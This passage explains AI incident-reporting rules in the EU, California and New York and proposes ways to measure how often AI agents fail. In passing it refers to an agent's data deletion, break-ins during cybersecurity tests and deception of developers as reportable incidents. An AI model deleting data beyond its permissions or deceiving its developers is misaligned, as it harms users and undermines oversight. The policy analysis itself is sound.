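The EU places a separate duty on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Such reports could greatly improve a causal model of how agents fail, though they wouldn't show how often agents fail. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission had itself questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

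California and New York have similar laws for developers of the largest models. The table draws on the text of California's statute, published by Counsel Stack, and on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
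| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What the reporting form must cover | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| Public access to individual reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Anonymised yearly summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Exposure or insurance claims | Not required | Not required |

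Most agent failures would fall far below New York's threshold for a critical safety incident. The state's definition covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases of death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, and deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably would not either, because they caused no known injuries or losses on that scale.

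The public can also report incidents in both states, and California already has a confidential portal for this (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). But the legal duty to report falls on the model's developer, not on a company that rents a coding agent, although that company is usually the first to know about a deletion. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that developers of models anyone can download often can't see what happens when other people run them. They recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying an agent, and basing the rules on the agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used to train its model.

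They also note that there are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents and that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. If companies use different definitions, the yearly summaries could add together events that aren't comparable. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could fix part of this. For example, it could ask companies how many tasks an agent had done since its last update.

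Article 73 doesn't require providers to publish their exposure either, and none of the three laws requires insurers to publish claims. Claims data would be useful because an insurer knows both how many customers it covers and how much it has paid out. If 1,000 insured companies made 20 claims for lost data in a year, the rate would be 2 claims per 100 companies. The data would still omit losses below the policy's excess and companies that no insurer would cover, but it would include costs, which are often missing from public records. *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares incidents with companies' financial filings, can't tell whether an incident missing from a filing cost nothing or had a cost the company didn't disclose.

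Pan and colleagues call for shared records that link each failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and the agent's settings. The invented company could now publish such a record, listing 3 recoverable deletions in 50,000 tasks along with the agent's version, permissions and backups. If a hundred companies each did this for 50,000 tasks, including companies with no deletions, outsiders could calculate a failure rate from 5 million tasks.
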